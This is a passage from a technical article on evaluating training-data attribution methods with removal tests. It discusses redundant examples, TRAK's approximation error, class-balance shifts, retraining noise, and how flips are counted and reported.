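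That proviso fails under amplification. In the frog example, the greedy search deletes C first, then D and E, because A and B still score zero. The fourth deletion removes one of the copies. The other copy's score jumps to 1.2 only after that, and deleting it brings the total to five. Hu and colleagues show that re-scoring can fail in the same way in linear regression with identical copies.

This is consistent with Huang and colleagues reporting no failures for the greedy search, because the two groups judge success differently. Huang and colleagues count a search as successful if it finds any small set whose removal reverses the conclusion, so finding five frogs out of 50,000 images is a success. Hu and colleagues want the set with the largest effect for its size, so deleting five frogs is a failure if deleting two would be enough. The difference matters little to someone who wants to know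 whether a prediction is fragile, but an estimate of data support based on the five frogs would be two and a half times too high.

Hu and colleagues also compared re-scoring with a single ranking on real data: a regression on the strength of concrete, a logistic regression on a dataset of waveforms, and a small neural network trained on handwritten digits. Re-scoring produced a larger average change at every set size they tried, and a larger change on most test examples. For the network, they averaged over five training runs and used approximations to reduce computation. The results are encouraging, but the network was very small.

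Non-additive effects also make the linear datamodeling score harder to interpret, because it adds up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. Hu and colleagues ask whether methods that do well on this metric are better at attribution or merely fit its additive assumption.

### Accurate enough for a removal test: the case of TRAK

Rank-and-pick has a second source of error in the individual scores, which are approximations. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, examined how much each step of TRAK distorts the true leave-one-out effect. They compared two extreme cases, a query identical to the training example and a query unrelated to it.

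Replacing the network with a linear approximation causes an error about as large as the effect being measured, so the scores are poor estimates of the effect's size. But the error is proportionally large for both related and unrelated examples, so related examples still score far above unrelated ones. The formula that approximates leaving out an example adds very little error. Random projection does the most harm. Compressing gradients from *d* entries to *k* multiplies the scores of related examples by about *k*/*d* and those of unrelated examples by about √(*k*/*d*). Compressing to a quarter of the length therefore cuts related scores to a quarter and unrelated scores to a half, which halves the ratio between them.

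Tong and colleagues measured this gap in a classifier with 200 parameters and three classes. They divided the 5th-percentile score of related examples by the 95th-percentile score of unrelated ones. A ratio above 1 means the two groups' scores barely overlap.

| Scores | Ratio |
| --- | --- |
| True leave-one-out effect | 1.66 |
| After linearisation | 1.49 |
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 75% | 1.42 |
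| TRAK, 50% | 1.11 |
| TRAK, 25% | 0.89 |
| TRAK, 10% | 0.42 |

This is fairly good news for a removal test, which depends only on which examples are in the top *k*. TRAK can get the exact order wrong and still choose many of the right examples.

Applying the result to image classifiers requires some caution because the proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, and a typical network has far more. Tailor and colleagues compressed the gradients of a CIFAR-10 network to 4,096 entries, a tiny fraction of their length, and TRAK still came close to the best methods in their removal test. How much compression a method can tolerate depends on the model (in the theory, on the size of its true parameters), so the percentages in the table don't apply to image classifiers. However, Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where projecting to too few dimensions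 weakened the ranking.

The analysis also concerns single examples, so it doesn't address redundancy. Frogs A and B each have a true leave-one-out effect of zero, so even a method that reproduced every leave-one-out effect exactly would rank them last.

### What a large removal count can mean

If it takes 800 deletions to flip the prediction for a query, the ranking may be poor, or any one of several hundred images may be enough to preserve the prediction.

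In the frog example, the leave-one-out ranking needs five deletions to flip the prediction because the ranking is poor. A different query might have a margin of 1.1 as long as the training set contains at least one of five near-identical frogs, and −1.0 otherwise. This query also needs five deletions, but no ranking could do better. Both queries contribute equally to a removal curve.

The margins recorded as examples are removed can hint at substitutes. They fall step by step for the original query (1.1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2), while for the query with five substitutes the margin stays at 1.1 until the last frog is removed. We would expect substitutes to produce a flat stretch followed by a sudden drop, but a ranking that begins with irrelevant images also produces a flat stretch. Sudden drops are also a problem for a search that interpolates linearly between budgets, because the estimated crossing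 point can fall well before the real one.

If a smaller set of examples also flips the query, the ranking was poor. On CIFAR-10, for example, datamodels needed far fewer deletions than the other methods. But a smaller set may exist even when many methods fail to find one, because they may all miss the same group of copies. An accurate count of deletions still needs interpreting, and *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) observes that existing methods measure how much a result changes but offer little guidance on what the change means. If many training examples can substitute for one another in supporting a prediction, each may have a leave-one-out score near zero, but that doesn't mean the model didn't use them.

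### Remedies

Re-scoring the remaining examples after each deletion handles cancellation and many cases of masking. This takes little compute for linear regression but a lot for networks, where deleting 200 images one at a time would take 200 rounds of retraining for every query. Deleting them in batches of 20 would cut this to ten rounds. Approximating the retrained model, as Yang and colleagues did, also saves time, but their repeated search still took 239 seconds for all the movie reviews represented as word counts, compared with 5 seconds for a single ranking.

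**Scoring interactions** between examples is an alternative that needs no retraining. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of examples in a set. If *f* is the query's loss, the predicted rise after deleting a set *S* from *N* training examples is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\, u_S ,$$

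where $u_S$ adds up the parameter shifts from the individual deletions (before dividing by *N*) and $H_f$ is the curvature of the query's loss. The first part is the usual sum of influence scores. The second is normally positive when the examples push the parameters in similar directions. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that two similar examples are redundant if they have the same label and complementary if their labels differ. On six combinations of dataset and model, including a ResNet-9, their scores matched the results of retraining without groups of examples much better than plain sums did.

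Selecting for diversity, the usual advice for dealing with redundancy, suits adding data better than removing it. A second copy of an example adds almost nothing to a training set, so a good method for choosing new data should skip it. In a removal test, the second copy may be what preserves the prediction, so a good method should delete it too. In the formula of Heo and colleagues, similarity between examples makes deleting them together more damaging than the sum of their individual scores suggests. The same term counts against similar examples when data is added.

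The two criteria that Tailor and colleagues propose differ in the same way. Suppose two copies of one image are the only evidence about a query, and the variance is 1 with neither copy, 1/2 with one and 1/3 with both. InfoGain starts from no data, so adding the first copy scores ½ log 2 (about 0.35) and adding the second scores only 0.20. InfoLoss starts from the full training set, so deleting one copy scores 0.20 and deleting the other scores 0.35. Recalculating after each step lowers the score of a near-copy under InfoGain but can raise it under InfoLoss.

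Their experiments partly support this. When they trained CIFAR-10 networks from scratch on only 500 images, accuracy was 35.3% with images chosen by InfoGain, 30.8% with random images, 23.2% with images chosen by EK-FAC influence and 15.7% with those chosen by TRAK. InfoLoss did much worse than InfoGain on this task. But the two did about equally well in the removal test, so the distinction may not matter much for ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. It should matter more for datasets with many near-copies.

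**Deleting duplicates as a group** is the most direct solution. This means finding near-copies, for example by similarity in a feature space, then scoring and deleting each cluster as a single item. In the frog example, the pair A and B has an effect of 1.2, or 0.6 per image, which ranks it ahead of C, D and E. Dividing by the number of images keeps large clusters from ranking first simply because of their size.

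*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) describes existing methods that score groups or cluster the training gradients, mostly to save computation. It also cites an earlier finding that summed scores can rank groups well but still be far from the actual size of their effects. Summing a cluster's scores is therefore not a safe way to predict a flip, and retraining without the cluster is better. Clusters that are too narrow leave a substitute in the training set, while clusters that are too broad include images unrelated to the prediction, so the test overstates the data support.

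A search for influential sets can also reveal duplicates that nobody was looking for. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) lists duplicated records among the problems its method can help detect, and reports that the method scales to millions of observations on a single processor thread. If duplicates turn up, it makes sense to count distinct items as well as deletions, because a prediction that flips after 200 deletions is far less robust than it looks if the 200 deleted images are copies of three photographs.

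## How removing examples of one class shifts the class balance

Most of the training images that an attribution method ranks highest for a frog query also show frogs, and deleting any frog images makes the network less likely to predict "frog". Some of the flipped predictions in a removal curve may therefore come from the number of frog images deleted, not from how the method ranked them.

### Why top-ranked examples share the query's label

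Gradient methods favour the query's class because their scores depend on the network's error signals. An example's error signal is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, with 1 subtracted from the probability of the correct class. If the query is a frog and the network gives it 0.7 for "frog" and 0.3 for "cat", the signal is −0.3 for "frog" and +0.3 for "cat". In the last layer, the dot product of two images' gradients is the dot product of their error signals multiplied by the dot product of their features. The table shows the dot product of the query's error signal with that of each of three invented training images.

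| Training image | Network's probabilities | Dot product with the query's error signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another frog | 0.8 frog, 0.2 cat | +0.12 |
| A bird | 0.8 bird, 0.2 cat | +0.06 |
| A cat | 0.8 cat, 0.2 frog | −0.12 |

If the frog, bird and cat examples have similar features, the frog ranks first and the cat is harmful. The bird helps a little because training on it makes the network less likely to predict "cat", the main competing class for the query.

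In practice, attribution methods differ in how strongly their rankings favour the query's class. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) measured how often the top-ranked training example belonged to the class the model predicted for the query. The average was 99.6% for gradient cosine similarity, 88.8% for cosine similarity in the last hidden layer, 70.1% for the gradient dot product and 37.2% for influence functions, though the last figure varied widely (±27 points).

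Gradient length probably explains much of the difference. An outlier or a mislabelled image can have such a long gradient that it ranks near the top for many queries of any class, and cosine similarity removes this advantage by dividing by the length. The test covers only the first example in each list, so it doesn't show the class mix of the top 1,000. But it suggests that two methods that remove the same number of examples can delete quite different numbers of frog images.

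### The size of the shift

Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate. For a query *x*, the log odds of "frog" against "cat" are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{frog}\mid x)}{P(\text{cat}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid \text{frog})}{P(x\mid \text{cat})} + \log\frac{n_{\text{frog}}}{n_{\text{cat}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training images in a class. Deleting *k* frogs at random leaves the first term on the right roughly unchanged and changes the second by log(1 − *k*/*n*), with *n* the original number of frogs. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, so deleting 250 of them changes the log frequency of the class, relative to any other, by −0.05. Deleting 1,280, or 25.6% of the class, changes it by −0.30.

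If the network's outputs are well-calibrated probabilities, the margin falls by the same amount. A fall of 0.30 flips a query only if the network's odds in favour of "frog" were no better than about 57 to 43. In the invented search described earlier, the frog query's margin fell by 0.8 between 80 and 160 deletions. The change in class frequency over that range would account for 0.016 of that fall, or 2%.

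The table repeats the sum for other datasets, on the assumption that every deleted example has the query's label.

| Training set | Examples per class | Deleted | Share of the class | Change in log frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 250 | 5% | −0.05 |
| | | 1,200 | 24% | −0.27 |
| | | 1,280 | 25.6% | −0.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, a quarter of the data | about 1,500 | 50 | 3% | −0.03 |
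| | | 300 | 20% | −0.22 |
| RTE | about 1,250 | 20 | 1.6% | −0.02 |
| | | 120 | 10% | −0.10 |
| ImageNet | about 1,300 | 130 | 10% | −0.11 |
| | | 1,000 | 77% | −1.47 |

The removal budgets for Fashion-MNIST and RTE come from Tailor and colleagues, who kept the largest shift on both datasets smaller than on CIFAR-10. Removing the same number of examples causes a larger shift when the training set is smaller. Bae and colleagues used only a tenth of Fashion-MNIST, about 600 images per class, so removing 300 images from one class would halve that class and change its log frequency by −0.69.

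*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* uses even smaller training sets of 500 images, with about 50 per class. A ranking that only put the query's class first could delete the entire class with 50 removals, while 50 random removals from the whole set would delete about five of its images. With so few images, beating random removal from the whole set is very weak evidence that a ranking is good. This may partly explain why scores from untrained networks did so well there, since those networks' gradients already depend on the labels.

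ImageNet's training set is huge, but it is divided into a thousand classes. If all the deleted images came from one class, the limit of 1,000 deletions that Singla and colleagues set would remove about three quarters of it. On Functional Map of the World, Ilyas and colleagues deleted up to 640 images at a time from a training set of 21,404 images in 62 categories. The average category has 345 images, so the largest deletions could remove an entire category.

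### When the estimate fails

The estimate applies to frogs deleted at random, but a removal test deletes the examples that an attribution method ranks highest. Suppose that 300 frogs and 100 cats in the training set closely resemble the query, and that the network's prediction in effect depends on their ratio. The log odds of frog are log 3, or 1.10. Deleting 250 random frogs removes about 15 of the 300, and the log odds fall to 1.05. Deleting 250 of the frogs that resemble the query leaves 50 against 100 cats, and the log odds fall to −0.69, which flips the prediction. Both deletions change the overall class balance by the same amount, so the ranking should get credit for the difference between the two resulting log odds, 1.74.

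The estimate is probably too high for clear-cut queries, even when the deletions are random. Singla and colleagues trained with label smoothing of 0.1, which sets the target for a frog image at 0.91 for "frog" and 0.01 for each of the nine other classes. A network that matches these targets has a margin of log 91, or about 4.5, and removing frogs from the training set doesn't change the targets. A clear-cut frog image should therefore lose less than 0.30 of its margin after random deletions, while an ambiguous one may lose the full 0.30.

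The estimate can also be too low. An overconfident network exaggerates differences between classes, so its margin may change more than the log frequency does. Removing frogs also leaves less variety to learn from. This loss of variety seems to have a small effect on CIFAR-10, where Ilyas and colleagues report that accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.8% when they trained on a random three quarters of the data. Random removal shrinks all ten classes together, so that drop reflects having less data, not a change in balance.

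### Evidence from random removal within the class

Deleting random images from the query's class directly measures the combined effect of the shift in class balance and the loss of variety. In the CIFAR-10 search by Ilyas and colleagues, this method and every other alternative to datamodels needed over 600 deletions to flip 20% of the queries, while datamodels flipped about half with 250 or fewer. Since 250 random deletions would flip fewer than 20%, the choice of images must account for at least 30 of the 50 percentage points. For the fifth of queries that datamodels flipped with fewer than 40 deletions, the class lost less than 1% of its images, so class balance can hardly have mattered.

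Removing zero-weight images barely moved the margin, but this check does not test the effect of shifting the class balance. The images were drawn at random from all those with zero weight, whatever their label, so removing them probably left the class balance much as it was.

In Bae and colleagues' test, random removal took images only from the query's class, while the attribution methods ranked the whole training set. Random removal therefore caused the largest class shift possible for the number of images removed, and any method that beat it did so with an equal or smaller shift. When two attribution methods are compared, class shift may explain part of the gap between their curves if one method's top *k* contains more images of the query's class than the other's.

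### Restricting removal to the query's class

Singla and colleagues delete only images with the query's label when they rank by similarity. They also tried ranking images from all classes, but deleting images from the restricted ranking flipped more predictions. They left gradient cosine similarity unrestricted because it already ranks images of the query's class near the top, as Hanawa and colleagues had found.

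There are two plausible reasons for the improvement. First, the restriction keeps cats that look like the query in the training set. Similarity has no sign, so an unrestricted ranking deletes these cats even though they push the network towards the wrong answer. Second, the restriction increases the class shift. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 nearest neighbours are cats and the rest are frogs. Deleting all 1,000 changes the log frequency of frogs relative to cats by only −0.09, because both classes shrink, while deleting 1,000 frogs changes it by −0.22. The ablation cannot separate the two effects because the restriction produces both.

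Tailor and colleagues applied the restriction to every method in their 2026 test to reduce the advantage of methods that favour the query's class, a bias for which they cite Hanawa and colleagues. Every method, including the random baseline, then deletes the same number of frogs at each budget, so any difference between two curves has to come from which frogs each method deletes. Tailor and colleagues caution that the restriction may have amplified their own methods' success.

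All the curves still include the class shift, which can turn a difference between rankings into a difference in flips. For a query with a margin of 1.0, removing the frogs chosen by method A might lower the margin by 0.9, and removing those chosen by method B might lower it by 0.5. The class shift from about 900 deletions on CIFAR-10 lowers it by another 0.2 in each case. Method A then flips the query (1.0 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.1) and method B does not. Method A did choose better, but neither method would have flipped the query without the class shift.

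The restriction also rules out some useful deletions. In the first table, the bird example supported the frog prediction by weakening "cat", but a restricted test cannot remove it. A restricted search still gives a valid upper bound on the data support, though the bound may be looser.

### Skewed classes in a different task

The experiment by Tailor and colleagues mentioned earlier gives further evidence that attribution scores favour some classes. They trained networks on coresets containing only the 100 to 5,000 top-ranked CIFAR-10 images. To rank the training images, they scored them for 500 test images at once and averaged each baseline method's scores over those test images.

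All four baselines (TRAK, EK-FAC influence, the gradient dot product and representation similarity) did worse than random selection. With 500 images, TRAK's accuracy was 15.7%, below the 20% a network would score by classifying two of the ten classes perfectly and never predicting the others.

Tailor and colleagues then required each method to choose the same number of images from every class. This quota substantially improved all four baselines and often lifted the strongest above InfoLoss. They conclude that class imbalance caused much of the baselines' original deficit. It did not cause all of the gap to InfoGain, which stayed ahead of them even with the quota.

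The result shows that the highest-scored images can be badly skewed by class even when the queries come from more than one class. It doesn't show how large the class shift is in a removal test. A coreset of 500 images may contain almost no images from some classes, while a removal test on CIFAR-10 leaves at least 74% of the query's class in the training set.

### Controls that would separate the two effects

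The simplest control is to subtract the result of random removal within the class at each budget. This works better for margins than for flips. In the example of methods A and B, random removal lowers the margin by 0.2 without flipping the query, so subtracting flips would credit method A with the whole flip. Subtracting margins correctly leaves 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B.

An experimenter could correct for the shift in class balance by adding log(*n*/(*n* − *k*)) to the retrained network's logit for the query's class before checking for a flip. The correction is 0.30 for 1,280 deletions on CIFAR-10. It needs no extra training, so anyone who has recorded the margins can apply it to a finished experiment. However, it depends on the Bayes estimate and would overcorrect for clear-cut queries.

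Retraining could correct the class balance by giving each remaining frog image more weight. After 1,280 deletions, a weight of 5,000/3,720, or about 1.34, restores the total weight of the class. This may have little effect on a network that already fits nearly all its training examples. It also increases the influence of the remaining frog images, including any that resemble the query.

Replacing the deleted examples with others of the same label restores the class balance without changing any weights. This requires spare data, which subsampled datasets already have. Tailor and colleagues left three quarters of Fashion-MNIST unused, about 4,500 images per class, and never deleted more than 300 images for a query. The replacements should be chosen at random. A few may resemble the query and restore some of its support, but random selection doesn't favor such examples.

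**Shrinking every class equally** needs no spare data. For each deleted frog, the experimenter deletes one random image from each of the other nine classes. With 1,280 frogs, this removes 12,800 images, about a quarter of CIFAR-10, and should lower accuracy by little more than a percentage point. The experimenter would then compare the result with a network trained after deleting equally many random images from each of the ten classes.

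So far, experimenters have used only part of the first control. Ilyas and colleagues, Bae and colleagues, and Tailor and colleagues all ran random removal within the class, but they report it as another baseline and do not subtract it from the other results. None of them describes a removal test with corrected outputs, reweighted classes, replacement examples or equal shrinkage. The coreset experiment comes closest in these studies to correcting the balance, but its quotas apply to the images kept for training, not to those deleted.

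## Retraining noise and the counting of flips

Two networks trained on the same images with different random seeds can disagree about a borderline photograph. For example, one may classify a frog correctly while the other classifies it as a cat. A removal test will count some of these disagreements as flips.

Such disagreement is common on CIFAR-10. The networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained were all right or all wrong on only a little over 30% of the test images. Those networks also differed in their training subsets, so random seeds explain only part of the variation. To isolate the effect of the seed, the group trained 200 networks on one fixed half of the data. Each image's margins were consistent with a normal distribution, so the share of networks that misclassify an image can be estimated from the mean and standard deviation of its margins. If a query's margins average 1.0 with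 a standard deviation of 0.5, zero lies two standard deviations below the average, and about 2.3% of networks will misclassify the query.

### How many networks decide a flip

Papers use quite different rules for calling a query flipped. Ilyas and colleagues average the margin over 20 networks and count a flip if the average is below zero. Singla and colleagues count a flip if most of five networks misclassify the query, though on ImageNet they train only one network per budget. Tailor and colleagues retrain once per query and budget, and *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* also describes a single retraining.

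Bae and colleagues count a query if three networks misclassify it "on average", which could mean that the average margin is negative or that most of the networks are wrong. In the earlier example, 12 of 20 networks were right but the average margin was negative. If margins are normally distributed, their average and median coincide, so the two rules agree given enough networks. They can disagree when there are only three networks or the distribution is skewed.

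The table shows how often each rule would count a query as flipped, assuming normal margins and independent seeds. The left column gives the query's true average margin, in standard deviations of the seed noise.

| True average margin | One network | Most of five | Average of three | Average of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 16% | 3% | 4% | under 0.1% |
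| 0.5 | 31% | 17% | 19% | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% | 13% |
| −0.5 | 69% | 83% | 81% | 99% |

A single network gives many false flips and misses real ones (see the last row). Using three networks helps less than you might expect when the margin is close to zero.

Ilyas and colleagues saw the benefit of averaging when they compared predicted with actual changes in margin. As they went from one retraining per deleted set to 20, the scatter around the predictions shrank and the correlation rose. Vary and colleagues give the formula behind this effect for the linear datamodeling score, in its version with Pearson correlation:

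$$\text{observed correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}} .$$

*R* is the number of networks trained on each subset, and λ is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. They estimate a median λ of 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2 and 0.19 for BERT on QNLI, a text classification task. On CIFAR-10, even a perfect attribution method would therefore show a correlation of only 0.48 with one network per subset, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with 20. On QNLI, it would reach 0.92 with one network per subset.

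The gap probably arises because BERT and GPT-2 start every run from the same pretrained weights, while the CIFAR-10 networks start from scratch. If so, relying on a single retraining is riskier for the image classifiers than for the models trained on RTE. The values of λ do not carry over directly to a removal test because they come from random halves of the data. A well-chosen deletion may change the margin by much more or much less than swapping one random half for another.

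Vary and colleagues also show that two networks per subset are enough to estimate the seed variance and correct the correlation for it. Researchers running a removal test could estimate its noise in the same way by training at least two networks per budget.

### Stopping at the first flip

Bae et al. and Tailor et al. stop testing a query once it flips, so noise can cause a flip at any of several tests but can't reverse one.

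Suppose the deletions have no effect, and noise alone flips a query with probability 3% at each of six budgets. If flips are independent across budgets, the probability that the query doesn't flip at any of them is 0.97⁶, or 83.3%. The test therefore counts 16.7% of queries as flipped by the last budget, although only 3% are misclassified at any one budget.

That is the worst case for an average flip rate of 3%. Real queries differ, and most are far from the decision boundary. If the 3% comes from a tenth of the queries, each with a 30% chance of flipping, only 8.8% of queries end up counted as flipped, because many of the flips are repeats on the same few queries.

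The bias can be larger when the deletions do lower margins, because more queries then have margins small enough for noise to push below zero. For example, a query's true average margin might be 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 standard deviations at four successive budgets, never falling below zero. With one network per budget, the test still has a 47% chance of counting the query as flipped by the fourth budget. Averaging the margins of three networks at each budget cuts this to 23%, and averaging 20 cuts it to about 1%.

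Every run has the same upward bias, so error bars don't reveal it. Tailor and colleagues plot the standard error across repeated runs, which measures how much the curve varies from run to run.

A no-removal curve would measure the part of the bias that the deletions don't cause. The experimenter retrains on the full data with new seeds and applies the same flip rule, giving each query the same number of chances to flip. All queries can share these networks because they all use the full data, so a test with six budgets and three seeds needs 18 extra networks, compared with up to 1,800 for each attribution method. Repeating the curve a few times would be wise, since one unusual network affects many queries at once. Ilyas and colleagues trained 10,000 networks on all of CIFAR-10 to measure the starting margins, which is enough for about 60 such curves under their rule.

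A random-removal curve includes the same noise, along with the effects of less data and shifted class balance discussed earlier. Subtracting this curve from a method's curve does not give the share of queries whose average margin fell below zero. For some queries, removing the top-ranked examples may have only reduced the margin, and noise, like class shift, may have reduced it further, enough to flip the prediction.

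The cleaner solution is to keep testing every query at every budget and report the share misclassified at each, which may fall as well as rise as the budget grows. Alternatively, the experimenter can check each flip with newly trained networks. In the CIFAR-10 search, this check confirmed 67% of the flips at the estimated crossing point and 92% after 20% more deletions.

### The choice of queries

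Noise also affects which queries enter the test. Tailor and colleagues accept a query if one trained network classifies it correctly, while Bae and colleagues require five networks to do so. A borderline query that 30% of networks get wrong passes the one-network screen 70% of the time but the five-network screen only 17% of the time. For a query with a 3% error rate, the figures are 97% and 86%. The stricter screen removes most of the queries that would have flipped on retraining even with no examples removed.

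Ilyas and colleagues do not say that they required networks to classify their 300 random queries correctly before any deletions. Their networks have an accuracy of 93% on the full data, so one would expect about 7% of the queries to need no deletions. This matters most at the left end of the curve, where 20% of the queries had an estimated data support below 40 images, and perhaps a third of those were misclassified from the start. The comparison with the other rankings should still hold, because they were tested on a subset of the same images and would have benefited from the same errors.

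Choosing queries with small margins raises every curve, even without noise. It can also change the gap between methods. Suppose method A's deletions lower every margin by 0.8 and method B's by 0.5. If every query starts with a margin of 0.4, both methods flip all of them. At 0.6, A flips all of them and B flips none, and at 1.0 neither flips any. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the starting margins.

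### Sampling error and paired comparison

With few queries, the flip rate is uncertain even if every flip is real. In the ImageNet test by Singla and colleagues, deleting fewer than 130 images flipped 16 of 30 queries, or 53%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 36% to 70%. With 100 queries and a similar rate, the interval would still be about 20 points wide.

These intervals are too wide for comparing methods on the same queries. Some queries are easier to flip than others, whichever method picks the deletions, and comparing the methods query by query cancels this shared variation. The comparison then depends on the number of queries that one method flips and the other doesn't.

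Suppose A flips 40 of 100 queries and B flips 30. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a difference of 10 points with a 95% interval from −3 to 23. The table shows two ways these totals could arise.

| Both flip | Only A flips | Only B flips | Neither flips | 95% interval for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | 12 | 2 | 58 | 3 to 17 points |
| 15 | 25 | 15 | 45 | −2 to 22 points |

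In the top row, method A flips almost every query that B flips, plus a dozen more, which is decent evidence that A is better. In the bottom row, the methods give different results on 40 queries, and A's lead could be luck. The removal curves would look the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each query. Retraining only once makes a result like the bottom row more likely, because a borderline query may flip under one method and not the other by chance.

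### Noise in the rankings

If every ranking in a test comes from one trained network, the results partly reflect that network's peculiarities. Adding more queries does not reduce this error, because all the queries share it.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much scores change from one network to another. They trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 training images and four seeds, and compared the scores for 200 test images between each pair of networks. When only the initial weights changed, TracIn scores had an average correlation of 0.78, but the top tenth of training images overlapped by only 56%. For influence functions, the correlation was 0.02 and the overlap was 26%, compared with the 10% overlap expected by chance. When only the order of the training data changed, the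 overlap was 79% for TracIn and 33% for influence functions.

The overlap matters more here than the correlation because a removal test deletes only the top-ranked images. But the test can still work with a low overlap if many images are nearly interchangeable, since two networks can rank different ones first and deleting either set can still flip the prediction.

Leave-one-out retraining was just as unstable, with an overlap of 19% when the initial weights changed. Karthikeyan and Søgaard concluded that it made a poor gold standard and proposed averaging scores over several networks. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* obtained accurate leave-one-out predictions by averaging over seeds, which counts against part of their diagnosis. Their advice to average scores has held up better. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* removed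 5,000 training images that attribution scores marked as harmful. Accuracy improved more when the scores were averaged over ten networks than when each network relied on its own.

Retraining noise can be large even for big deletions. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* reports retraining a generator without one of 12 clusters of images. Models retrained with different seeds agreed on the most influential cluster only 25% of the time, against 8.3% by chance. Averaging the effects over five seeds raised the measured success of the best similarity method from 32% to 52%. The method had not changed, so much of its apparent error came from noise in the retraining results used to score it.

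### Changes in the whole distribution

Averaging over retraining runs can hide important changes. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* treats training as a draw from a distribution of possible models and examines how removing data changes that distribution. The change may be in the mean, the variance or the overall shape. The paper measures changes in overall shape with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to move the old distribution's probability to turn it into the new one.

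In a small regression problem, the example with the largest Wasserstein effect was not the one with the largest effect on the mean. Removing it shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between training runs. The paper also identifies handwritten digits whose removal changes the variance a lot but the mean very little, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

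For a flip test, this means that the choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose a frog query's margins average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a deletion doubles the standard deviation without changing the average. The share of networks that misclassify the frog rises from 2.3% to 16%. A test that looks only at the average margin finds no effect, while a single retraining now has a 16% chance of a flip. For normal distributions, the Wasserstein distance used in the paper is

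$$W_2 = \sqrt{(\text{change in mean})^2 + (\text{change in standard deviation})^2},$$

which gives 0.5 here.

*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines influence by how easily one could tell models trained with a set of examples from models trained without it. Its score μ expresses this as the distance between two bell curves, in standard deviations. If a deletion lowers the average margin by 0.5 and the seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, then μ has a size of 1. Someone guessing from one network's margin whether the examples had been deleted would still be wrong about 31% of the time.

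They also point out that no single average can determine which example matters more. Removing one example might raise accuracy by 0.1 points every time, and removing another might raise it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and not at all in the rest. The average gain is the same, but someone who retrains once should prefer the first removal, while someone who trains many models and keeps the best should prefer the second.

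*MAGIC* (2025) instead aims to predict how one specific trained model would have turned out with different data, with the randomness of training held fixed, which makes perfect prediction possible in principle. But fixing the seed in a removal test does not necessarily remove the noise. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* notes that deleting even a few examples changes which batch the later ones fall into, and that small differences early in training can lead to a very different network.

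Random removal is still a useful control when the outcome is a distribution. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) reports that deleting highly attributed images shifted the distribution of retrained image generators more than deleting the same number of random images did.

### Margins, flips and what to report

Seed noise can bias the flip rate but not the average drop in margin. It raises some margins and lowers others, so it cancels in the average over queries, even with one retraining per query. But when noise pushes a query's margin across zero, the query counts as a flip no matter how far the margin moved.

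The same average drop in margin can correspond to different numbers of changed predictions. If method A lowers every margin by 0.4, and method B lowers a quarter of them by 1.6 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average drop is 0.4 for both. If all margins started at 1.0, A flips no predictions and B flips a quarter of them. Margins are also hard to compare between networks whose logits have different scales.

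Publishing the margin of every retrained network would avoid having to choose. For a test the size of the one by Bae and colleagues, that is at most 10,800 numbers per dataset, a small file. Readers could then apply any flip rule, pair the methods query by query and look for changes in spread. The experimenter has to keep retraining after the first flip, and should also publish the margins of networks trained on the full data.

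The file would still need to state how the queries were selected, whether the seeds were fixed or varied, and how many networks produced each ranking. Without the number of networks, a reader cannot tell a better attribution method from one that averaged over more networks.

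## Removal tests on language models and image generators

A language model's answer to a factual question can change from right to wrong, even though the model doesn't choose from a fixed list of classes. Park and colleagues used this in a 2023 removal test on mT5, a multilingual language model. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller dataset) on texts annotated with the facts each one states. They then deleted some of the texts, retrained the model and measured its accuracy on questions about those facts.

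Deleting the texts that TRAK ranked highest cut accuracy by 34%, while deleting the closest texts according to BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, cut it by 10%. Deleting the texts annotated as stating the fact cut it by only 12%, which is surprising because the model would seem most likely to have learned the fact from those texts.

Several things could explain this result. The annotations may miss some of the texts that state the fact. The model may also infer the answer from texts that don't state it. If one text says that a composer was born in Salzburg and another says that Salzburg is in Austria, the model can learn the composer's country of birth even though neither text is annotated with that fact. mT5 was also pretrained on a large amount of web text, so it may have learned some of the facts before fine-tuning. In that case, fine-tuning mainly taught it how to answer this kind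 of question, and texts with a similar form could matter more than texts with the right content. Finally, if only a few texts state a fact, there is little to delete, while a ranking can supply as many examples as the test removes.

### Outcomes without a class label

Questions with checkable answers allow something close to a flip. For ordinary prose, experimenters use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *T* tokens (words or pieces of words) $w_1, \dots, w_T$,

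$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right),$$

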